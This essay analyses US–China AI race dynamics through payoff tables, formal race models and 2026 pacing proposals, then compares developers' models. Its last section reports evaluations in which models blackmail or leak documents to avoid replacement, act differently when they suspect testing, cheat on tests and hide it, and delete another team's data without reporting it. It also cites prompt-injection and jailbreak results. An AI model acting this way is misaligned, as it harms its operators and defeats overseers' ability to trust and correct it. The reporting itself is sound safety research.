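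The last row describes a *trust dilemma*, also called a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone, but a hunter who waits for the stag without a partner gets nothing. Similarly, each country in the last row wants to hold back if it trusts the other to do so. If you think your rival will hold back with probability r, your expected payoff is 5r from holding back and 3r + (1 − r) from racing, so holding back is better if r is more than one third. With the payoffs in the first three rows, holding back is never better than racing, even if you are certain your rival will hold back.

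*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) had already described superintelligence as a trust dilemma. People justify racing by assuming that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that these same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, partly because they give the losing side a reason to attack. They also see a danger to democracy in the winning country, whose rulers could use superintelligence against their own citizens. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes a related case that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Dung co-wrote that paper, so this is partly the same argument from the same people.

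All four versions of the table rank both countries racing above losing to a lone racer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention in a footnote that this may be wrong, because extinction could be much worse than domination by a rival. If both countries racing scored −1 instead of 1, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced. But if racing alone still scored 4, each country would want to convince the other that it would never back down. Yudkowsky and Soares would give the lone racer a terrible score too, so on their view the difficulty is getting governments to believe that nobody has a reason to race.

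### If a rival races regardless

With any of the four sets of payoffs, a country whose rival is certain to race does better by racing too. Most of the haste, secrecy and fear would exist even if the country stayed out, so one more racer adds little danger. In the terms of the first section, k is small, while a careful country still gives up qG by staying out. An American official who thinks China's government is reckless or tyrannical could accept most of the case against racing and still conclude that restraint would only change who builds advanced AI first.

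There may also be more than one rival. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, who counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If many projects can build superintelligence, the least cautious one may determine what happens to everyone. Few of those projects have enough computing power to compete today, but more could compete as AI becomes cheaper to build.

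Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race, and that each country influences the other's decision. When one country races, the other has more reason to fear defeat and less reason to believe that both could hold back. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

The tables leave this influence out because they treat the two choices as independent. Suppose your rival has a 90% chance of racing if you race and a 50% chance if you hold back. With the second row's payoffs, you would expect 1.3 from racing and 1.5 from holding back, so holding back is better even though racing looked better whatever the rival did. With the supporters' payoffs in the first row, racing is still better, by 2.2 to 1.5. The result depends on how much one country's restraint would change the other's plans, and nobody has measured that.

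A country can also try to stop its rival from racing. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed that states threaten to sabotage any project that gets close to superintelligence, with cyberattacks if possible and missiles as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain some time, but are unsure whether it would be worth the risk. If companies learned to block cyberattacks, the threat would rely on missiles alone. A government that wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous system might then start a war.

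### Whether China is racing

China shows little interest in a race to superintelligence in its published plans. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The initiative aims to spread AI across industries, mainly to help the economy and deal with demographic problems. In its Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, China promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also hasn't pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would need.

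Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. But their companies have far less money than their American competitors. Zhipu raised about $2 billion in its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Several leading Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, because they think AGI has to learn by acting in the physical world.

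American AI companies have had reasons to exaggerate the threat from China. According to Transformer, Altman warned US intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that OpenAI could compete with it. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. Companies have since used the fear of losing to China to argue against safety legislation, including California's SB 1047.

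These sources aren't fully independent. Transformer's article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose research Dung, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Rendall also rely on. Public plans can't rule out a secret project, and Chinese officials could change their minds after seeing how fast American AI improved in 2026. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. A Chinese company could also build superintelligence for profit without a national plan. The evidence makes it unlikely that China's government had committed itself to a race by early 2026, but it doesn't show what the government would do if it came to believe that superintelligence was close.

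The United States hasn't consistently acted like a country in a race either. The Trump administration has let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, with conditions. A government that thought its survival depended on reaching superintelligence first would be unlikely to sell its rival the chips to build it.

American talk of a race may still affect China's decisions. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, was at a conference in Shanghai when the US government released its AI Action Plan, which begins by saying that America is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said at one session that this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. This is only one person's remark, but it describes the kind of effect Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect.

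### Whether a slower leader slows its followers

If Chinese companies learn much of what they know from American models, the United States could slow them down by slowing its own development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written shortly after the July 2026 employees' statement described below, estimates that American AI is about 4 to 8 months ahead. But it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted, because Chinese companies would have no new American models to distil and no new methods to copy.

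We can use these figures to estimate roughly how much China's progress depends on American work. Suppose a share s of China's progress comes from that work and stops when America stops. China then moves at 1 − s times its usual speed and takes L / (1 − s) months to close a gap of L months. If closing the gap takes twelve months, s is two thirds for a four-month gap, one half for a six-month gap, and one third for an eight-month gap.

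Nobody knows whether the true share is that large. The blog post *America First* suggests that pacing American models might slow the rest of the world without any treaty, but it describes this as speculation and calls for measuring how much of each Chinese release depends on American models. Chinese researchers have also pioneered several techniques that American companies now use.

Slowing down could even help the United States stay ahead. American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign governments, so if they race to superhuman AI, China may steal it soon afterwards. The AI Futures Project thinks a country that slowed its AI development while rushing to improve security might end up with a larger lead when it mattered.

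If the United States slowed down on its own, it would have about a year before it had to speed up again or let China pass it. The AI Futures Project thinks a year could still help a lot. In an example with deliberately rough numbers, it puts the chance of an AI takeover at 75% if American companies go at full speed, and at around 40% if the government limits the risk they take while keeping America ahead of China. An international agreement could extend the slowdown to years or even decades.

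### Attempts at joint restraint in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement by employees of the frontier developers, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development. According to its website, 1,171 people have signed it, including Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that no company or country was willing to stop alone. The statement is an unusually public admission that the people building AI may need to slow down, but it doesn't commit any of them to doing so.

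Amodei proposed a plan with three steps in September:

1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with proper attention to how anyone would verify an agreement.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which Altman promised to match. The news agency ANI reported in September that Altman also agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and that Musk posted "Dario is right". Musk didn't commit his company to anything by posting this. Before Amodei published his plan, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had supported being able to slow down, according to a comment that Stephanie Chan of Google added to *Pacing the Frontier*.

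President Trump was much less receptive. Rendall and colleagues quote his proclamation "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and cite a 14 September New York Times report that he thought a smart president was enough to rein in AI. His opposition matters most for the second step, which depends partly on the antitrust exemption that Amodei wants.

After Trump met Xi Jinping, the US government announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios and Reuters. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, The Express Tribune reported. The next day, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News and the Associated Press. Warning each other about an escaped AI could prevent a disaster or a misunderstanding,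 but the two countries can do that while they race.

Beijing has reasons to be suspicious of American proposals to slow down. Chinese leaders have spoken out against "new historical injustices" in AI, according to *America First*, and a limit on progress could look like a way to preserve America's lead. Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips while it seeks China's cooperation on safety, so he would be asking China both to slow down and to accept a permanent disadvantage. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the public and industry received an earlier Anthropic call for a global pause more coolly than the company expected. Chinese officials may not share this academic view.

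In November, Amodei welcomed the new hotline and outlined five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Chinese companies wouldn't have to obey such a law or the 60–90-day wait he wants it to include.

| Attempt | What it seeks | What it commits anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | Ways to pace automated AI development internationally | Nothing; it is a request to the US government |
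| Amodei's three steps, September | Evaluators, then limits agreed by companies and governments | The first step, for Anthropic; Altman promised to match it |
| US–China agreement, September | A channel for incidents and further talks | Communication between the two governments |
| Amodei's five principles, November | A law that applies to all American frontier developers | Nothing unless Congress acts, apart from Anthropic's voluntary measures |

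The White House Accord is voluntary too, and by November Anthropic's own delays were the most concrete result of all the discussion about pacing.

### Why verification matters so much

A country that holds back while its rival secretly races gets the worst payoff in every version of the table. Each country therefore needs to know what the other is doing, and promises are poor evidence. Inspections would make each more confident that the other was holding back. They would also discourage cheating if violators could expect severe punishment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest economic sanctions as a starting point but admit there are few concrete proposals for enforcement.

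Inspectors also have to find cheating quickly. Suppose a rival would need six months to catch up with a country that has paused. If inspectors notice the cheating after two months, the paused country can start again while it is still ahead, but if they take nine, it will already be behind. America would also need timely information if it slowed down alone and planned to speed up when China got close, because it would have to be able to tell how close China was.

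Computing power is the easiest thing to check, since developers train the most advanced models in large data centres that are difficult to hide. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring American companies to use perhaps 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. Auditors inside the companies could check this, and the project expects few companies to risk tampering with the equipment. A government could do much more to fool inspectors, so an international agreement would need stronger methods, such as devices that monitor the traffic between chips.

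Inspectors verifying an agreement might learn secrets that help their own country's companies. Better algorithms could eventually let a developer train a dangerous model with fewer chips, which would be easier to hide. An agreement could also leave many chips idle, and if it broke down, countries might use them for a sudden burst of progress. The harm from an unstable agreement could therefore outweigh the benefit of the time it gained.

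Amodei says embedded evaluators are the key to verifying any promise to slow down. They can help Americans check on American companies, but the Chinese government would need a reason to trust what a Californian non-profit says about Anthropic. The AI Futures Project expects that agreeing on auditors will be harder for the two governments than for the United States alone. It also warns that without preparation, an agreement might require countries to switch off most of their AI chips for a time. The Institute for Progress (IFP) therefore recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification methods before either country needs them.

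Countries can share safety research without inspecting each other. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which make it harder for anyone to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Rendall and colleagues argue that countries should share alignment solutions for the same reason, since nobody gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes AI obedient also makes it more useful to its owner, whereas a lock doesn't make a warhead more destructive. A government that feared misuse more than misalignment might keep such a method secret.

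## What formal models say about leads and caution

The payoff tables in the previous section gave each country only two choices, to race or to hold back. Developers also choose how careful to be, and one with a comfortable lead can be more careful than one whose rival is close behind. Researchers have modeled that choice mathematically since at least 2013.

### How a lead pays for caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability equal to that team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

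A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who succeeds if e is 0, and it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose two teams each know how capable the other is, and the follower is behind the leader by d. We can find out how careful the leader will be by asking when the follower would want to overtake it.

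1. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d.
2. Winning this way is worth about s − d to the follower, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster.
3. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s.
4. Overtaking pays if s − d is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > d/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of d/e, or complete safety if d/e is more than 1, which matches the paper's result. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower then gets 0.2 whether or not it overtakes. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the follower would get almost 0.6 by overtaking and only 0.4 by letting the leader win.

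Doubling the lead to 0.4 would double the leader's safety to 0.8, which supports the argument that a lead allows time for safety work. But halving the enmity would have the same effect without a larger lead.

Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss what would happen, with the same numbers, if the leader could commit to complete safety whatever its rival did. The follower would overtake it with a safety level just below 0.8, and the chance of disaster would be about 20% instead of 60%. The world would be safer even though the leader lost, because the danger comes from the teams undercutting each other. This works only because the follower is as good at safety as the leader. Losing to an incompetent follower could be much worse.

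### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also ask whether teams behave more safely when they know more. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners. The table gives the chance of disaster when we put μ = 1.5 into their formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
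|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

A race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would win them the race or only add risk to a race they would have won anyway. Whether teams should know about their rivals as well as themselves depends partly on how hostile they are to each other.

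Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely because it narrows the average gap between the best team and the second best, from 0.5 with two teams to 0.25 with five. But adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. With μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1%.

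In this model the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. Its decisiveness parameter measures how much a small advantage improves a country's chance of winning. A country whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time if decisiveness is 1, and 88% if it is 10. As decisiveness rises without limit, the paper's results for two countries that know each other's capabilities approach the d/e rule.

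In one formal model, races are usually more dangerous when small advantages settle them, because cutting a corner is then more likely to bring victory. Two countries that can see each other's progress may discover that they are far apart and compete less intensely, or that they are nearly level and cut corners. The second effect can dominate when small advantages settle the race, so that openness makes a disaster more likely, but openness makes the race safer when luck matters more.

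Wrong information can be dangerous too. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States rushed to build missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Altman's story about a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI could have had a similar effect if American officials had believed it. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose this case and several others to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it.

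A longer lead isn't always safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* models countries deciding when to use a risky technology. If the rivals are moderately hostile, the follower uses the technology only if it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of that work found that a bigger gap raises the risk when the rivals are very hostile.

### When nobody can buy complete safety

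Armstrong and colleagues assume that any team can make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough, which may not be true while alignment is unsolved. We can extend their model by multiplying the chance of success, s, by a ceiling, a, which stands for how solvable alignment is in the time available. An AI then works safely with probability a × s, so even a team that takes every precaution has only probability a of success.

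The ceiling doesn't change how careful the leader is. The follower now compares a(s − d) with (1 − e)as, and a cancels out. The leader still chooses d/e. With an enmity of 0.5, doubling the lead has these effects:

| Ceiling (a) | Success with a lead of 0.2 | Success with a lead of 0.4 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 36% | 72% | 36 points |
| 0.05 | 2% | 4% | 2 points |

The last column also shows the most extra risk worth accepting to get the longer lead. A lead longer than 0.5 adds no safety in either case, because the leader already takes every possible precaution.

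This extension treats the ceiling as fixed, but a developer might raise the ceiling by using its lead to find better alignment methods. People who think the builder matters may also believe that a careful developer has a higher ceiling than a reckless one. But if the ceiling is low for everyone, teams in the model cut exactly as many corners as they would if alignment were easy.

### A catastrophe that drops out of the decision

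Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a similar result about the size of the catastrophe. His paper first appeared in December 2025 and is best known for what he calls the "suicide region". Two players are racing to deploy AGI, and the loser gets none of the prize. Let V be the value of the prize, π the chance that the AGI is aligned, D the cost of a catastrophe to each player, and I the cost of building the system. A player expects to get

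πV − (1 − π)D − I

if it deploys first, and

−(1 − π)D

if its rival does. The difference is πV − I, which doesn't contain D. A player suffers the same catastrophe whoever causes it, so the size of the catastrophe gives it no reason to let its rival go first.

Suppose the prize is worth 60, building costs 10 and the chance of alignment is 50%.

| Cost of a catastrophe | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy | Advantage of deploying first |
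|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −30 | −50 | 20 |
| 1,000 | −480 | −500 | 20 |

Both players would get 0 if neither deployed, yet each would rather deploy than let the other do it. The suicide region is the range of prizes for which this happens. It runs from 20 to 120 in the first row and from 20 to 1,020 in the second, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which players race even though they expect to lose by it.

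Equal danger alone need not stop a race. In this example the danger is the same whoever deploys, but both players still want to be first because of the prize. Equal danger is a stronger reason not to race when catastrophe is almost certain. If the chance of alignment were 1%, the prize would have to be worth more than 1,000 to justify spending 10 on it, and if the chance were zero, no prize would be big enough. Yudkowsky and Soares hold a view close to the zero-chance case, but a government that put the danger at 50% for everybody might still race.

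A player that thinks it is more careful than its rival has an additional reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". It equals the loss from a catastrophe, D, multiplied by the difference between the two players' chances of alignment. If the player's chance is 50%, the rival's is 30% and D is 100, the premium is 20, and the advantage of deploying first doubles to 40. The premium grows with D, so the player most afraid of AI may be the most eager to build it. Tan cites Amodei, Musk and Altman as examples of people who reason this way.

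Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race, because it would only persuade people that D is larger. But a disaster might instead persuade them that alignment is harder than they thought. In his formula, halving the chance of alignment from 50% to 25% doubles the smallest prize worth racing for, from 20 to 40. Several of the pauses in 2026 followed incidents that showed how hard alignment is.

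### When holding back can prevent the disaster

The catastrophe drops out only because Tan assumes that the rival will deploy if you don't. Suppose instead that there is a chance r that your restraint leads your rival to hold back too, so that nobody deploys. Waiting then costs you only (1 − r)(1 − π)D, and deploying is better only if

πV − I > r(1 − π)D

The decision now depends on D again. With the numbers above, holding back is better if r is more than 40% when a catastrophe means a loss of 100, and more than 4% when the loss is 1,000. The worse the catastrophe, the less a player has to trust its rival. If restraint is certain to prevent the catastrophe, r is 1, and the player deploys only if it expects to gain overall.

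Tan contrasts his result with a RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment outweighs the advantage of being first. He says the models differ because theirs starts before the race and his starts when it is under way. If so, agreements are easier to reach before each side has concluded that the other won't stop.

Promising the loser a share of the prize would also help. In the example where a catastrophe costs 100, a share of about 45% would remove the incentive to deploy too early. Tan also considers making developers post a bond that they would forfeit if they deployed an uncertified AGI. The bond would have to be twice the cost of global ruin to each player to eliminate the suicide region. He admits nobody could pay that much, but a smaller bond would still discourage some unsafe deployments.

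Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can slow down or speed up at any time. Safety research advances at its own steady speed, which is below the firms' top speed. There is no danger as long as neither firm gets ahead of safety research. Both firms care only about their profits, which a disaster would end.

If the risk from racing is low, both firms race. If it is moderate, racing and pacing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. If it is high, it doesn't make sense for both firms to race all the time, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Faster safety research makes cooperation easier. If firms face the same constant risk whenever they are ahead of safety research, raising the speed of that research from 50% to 90% of the firms' top speed cuts the minimum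 risk at which pacing is stable to a fifth of its previous level.

In the model's pacing equilibrium, the leader lets the follower catch up, and the two then advance together at the speed of safety research. Amodei, by contrast, wants pacing to preserve America's lead. The firms in the model also know exactly how fast they can safely go, which real developers don't know while alignment is unsolved.

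Fudenberg and Koh are more positive about openness than Armstrong and colleagues. In their model, pacing may fail if firms can hide their best models for long, and embedded evaluators could shorten that time. The two models reach different conclusions because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level only once, so they can use information about a rival only to decide when to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see, which gives each a reason not to cheat.

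### Leaders who pause and followers who don't

In Roussel and colleagues' model, countries choose between pausing, which makes their AI completely safe, and racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if they win. Pausing lowers a country's chance of winning but doesn't eliminate it. The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty. The lead in this example gives the leader an 88% chance of winning if both countries pause or both race. A cost of 1 means losing control is as bad as winning safely is good.

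| Country | Pauses if its rival pauses, when losing control costs more than | Pauses even if its rival races, when losing control costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader | 0 | 1.4 |
| Follower | 3.6 | 16.4 |

If the harm from losing control is set at 2, two evenly matched countries could both pause, provided they trusted each other. If one country leads, it pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower races. The chance of catastrophe is then about 6%, compared with 15% if both race and zero if both pause. A lead would therefore reduce the risk if the two countries were going to race anyway, but increase it if they could have agreed to pause.

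People playing a simplified AI race behaved somewhat like this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's choice in the previous round. This is only weak evidence about how a real AI company would act when behind, because its staff have far more at stake and must answer to lawyers, regulators and colleagues.

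### What one developer's restraint achieves

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three companies, from AI that can automate programming for AI research to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. He roughly estimates that companies that race would take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a shared limit on the computing power used to improve capabilities, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

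If only one company follows the limit, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less. Devoting more computing power to safety is also a poor substitute for slowing down. Making every company raise the share it devotes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the risk to about 54%. Gan concludes that the White House Accord won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from speeding up.

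He finds that companies in his model would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability discoveries immediately, since none could then get ahead. But he counts only the danger of misalignment, and publishing the discoveries would also help people who want to misuse AI.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project. He then set the strength of competition so that companies would race at the speed he had assumed, so his results don't measure how strong competition really is. He also assumes that a year of safety research at the usual level removes almost two thirds of the danger at every later stage. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down would only leave people living with dangerous systems for longer. So his estimate of what a slowdown could achieve depends on alignment being solvable in the time gained, as does the value of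 a lead in Armstrong's model.

### Comparing the models with real developers

The d/e rule is too pessimistic about companies at this stage. Taken literally, it implies that two level teams take no precautions, but OpenAI and Anthropic were about level in November 2026 and both still took some. Anthropic even delayed a training run.

The delay has several possible explanations. A small advantage may matter less than Armstrong and colleagues assume, which would fit Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. The companies may not mind each other's success very much. Amodei may fear a disaster more than he wants to win, or Anthropic may expect its caution to please customers, recruits and regulators. We can't tell from the delay which of these is true. If Anthropic delayed mainly because it was good for business, we should expect it to be less cautious when caution becomes worse for business.

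Treating a company or a country as one player also leaves out much of what determines its choices. A few safety researchers may persuade a company to stop, and an election may replace a government that had promised to stop. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge that their model omits the possibility that the loser of a race might later build its own superintelligence.

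None of these models can establish whether a careful developer is more likely to keep control of a superintelligence, because the modellers have to assume the answer. Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team has the same ability to make AI safe. Tan works out what a player would do if it believed it was safer than its rival, but not whether that belief would be correct. To find that out, we need evidence about the systems that more and less careful developers have built.

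## Whether careful developers get better-behaved systems

Nobody can test the equal-danger claim directly, because it is about superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet. But developers already differ in how much care they take, and outsiders have compared their models. If care made no difference even to today's models, the equal-danger claim would look stronger. If care makes a large difference now, we still have to ask whether that would last as models become more capable.

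These comparisons separately measure two things that people call "safety". The first is safeguards against misuse, which determine whether a model helps someone who asks for something harmful. The second is the model's own conduct, meaning whether it breaks rules or goes beyond its instructions when nobody has asked it to. In the formula for a single developer's risk, safeguards affect u, the chance of misuse, and conduct is the closest thing we can observe to m, the chance of losing control.

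### Safeguards against misuse

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, compared DeepSeek models with American ones. R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model it tested, complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested how easily an attacker could hijack an AI agent by planting instructions in material the agent reads. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents based on American frontier models.

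The comparison may be slightly unfair to DeepSeek. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from their weights instead of using DeepSeek's online service, so the tests left out any filters that service adds. The American models included Anthropic's Opus 4, whose weights aren't public, so its results may include protections that DeepSeek's don't. CAISI is also part of the US government, which sees China as its main rival in AI.

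A later test by the research group FAR.AI found much the same weakness, though. In *Security Stress Test*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request the testers made directly, but attackers with little skill got past its safeguards 98–100% of the time. One public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged. This is hard to blame on the difficulty of alignment, since DeepSeek could have found the problem by trying a published attack on its own model.

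Other Chinese developers have done somewhat better. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, from Zhipu AI, might resist jailbreaks and hijacking better than the other Chinese open models it had tested. GLM-5.2 still blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and it would help develop cyberattacks. When CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

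All these models have open weights, so anyone who runs one on their own computers can get around its safeguards, however well the developer trained it. Whether a developer publishes a powerful model's weights may therefore affect misuse by strangers more than how carefully it trained the model to refuse.

Careful developers can make their safeguards more effective with known methods, but these safeguards mainly protect against customers and outside attackers. The owners of a superintelligence could remove any safeguard that got in their way, so a low rate of successful jailbreaks gives us little reason to trust the owners.

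### How reviewers grade the companies

To see whether careful developers get better-behaved models, we need a measure of care that doesn't depend on the models' behaviour. The best-known one comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, which asks a panel of academics and governance experts to grade the companies. For an earlier edition, the panel used public documents and the companies' answers to a survey (Fortune, 2025).

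The latest edition covers nine companies. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66), ahead of OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades combine technical risk assessment with governance, transparency and safety frameworks, and eWeek warns that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs.

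The failing companies come from the United States, China and Europe, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concludes that inadequate safety is a global problem. It is therefore risky to judge how careful a developer is by its country. Rankings also change quickly. Between two editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A policy that relies on a particular company being the careful one could be out of date within a year.

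The index also shows that even the leading companies take little care by the reviewers' standards. In the December 2025 edition, every company got a D or an F for existential safety, which covers its plans for controlling any superintelligence it builds. The summer 2026 reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Comparing existing companies therefore means comparing mediocre safety practice with bad safety practice. If their systems differ only slightly in behaviour, a far more careful developer might still do much better.

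### How models behave when they could cheat

In *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025, Lynch, Wright and colleagues tested 16 models from several developers. They gave each model control of a fictional company's email and a harmless business goal. They then gave it information showing that the company planned to replace it, or that the company's direction now conflicted with its goal. In one scenario, the model also had access to an executive's secret, which it could use to protect itself.

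Models from every developer sometimes blackmailed the executive or leaked the company's documents. In one version of the blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive 96% of the time, compared with 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. So a model from Anthropic, the company with the best reputation for safety, did as badly as any of them. Directly telling the models not to do these things helped, but didn't stop the behavior entirely.

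The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals, so these percentages don't measure how often a model would blackmail anyone in normal use. Some models also seemed to suspect they were being tested. In a version where Claude Opus 4 first considered whether the situation was real, it blackmailed someone 55% of the time when it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of the time when it wrote that it wasn't. This makes developers hard to compare, because a model that is better at recognising tests could get a better score without being better behaved.

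Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in summer 2025 and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved better overall than its own Opus 4, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with dangerous requests. OpenAI found that Claude models were good at following their developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but resisted some jailbreaks less well than o3 did. The Claude models also refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of how often models make up facts, which avoids errors but makes the models less useful.

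OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o3 in the same week, so the large difference in their behavior can't come from the company's general character. How a company trains a particular model may matter as much as which company it is.

In July 2026, AISI reported on cheating in its cyber tests. It defines cheating as breaking a test's rules, or going outside its scope, to reach the goal by a shortcut. Every model AISI checked for cheating tried it, and the models didn't reliably admit it when asked. They also often left it out of their written reasoning, which makes cheating harder to catch by reading that reasoning.

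AISI ran each model 475 times. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. With that many runs, a difference of 3.5 percentage points could easily be chance, so the results give little reason to prefer either company.

Gray Swan, an AI safety company, found much bigger differences. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the company's test, which puts agents through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in storage that several teams share deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. The table compares some results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and from press reports about it, with the Future of Life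 Institute's grades.

| Developer | Grade for safety practice, summer 2026 | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| OpenAI | C | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Google DeepMind | C | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google DeepMind | C | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google DeepMind | C | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | F | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

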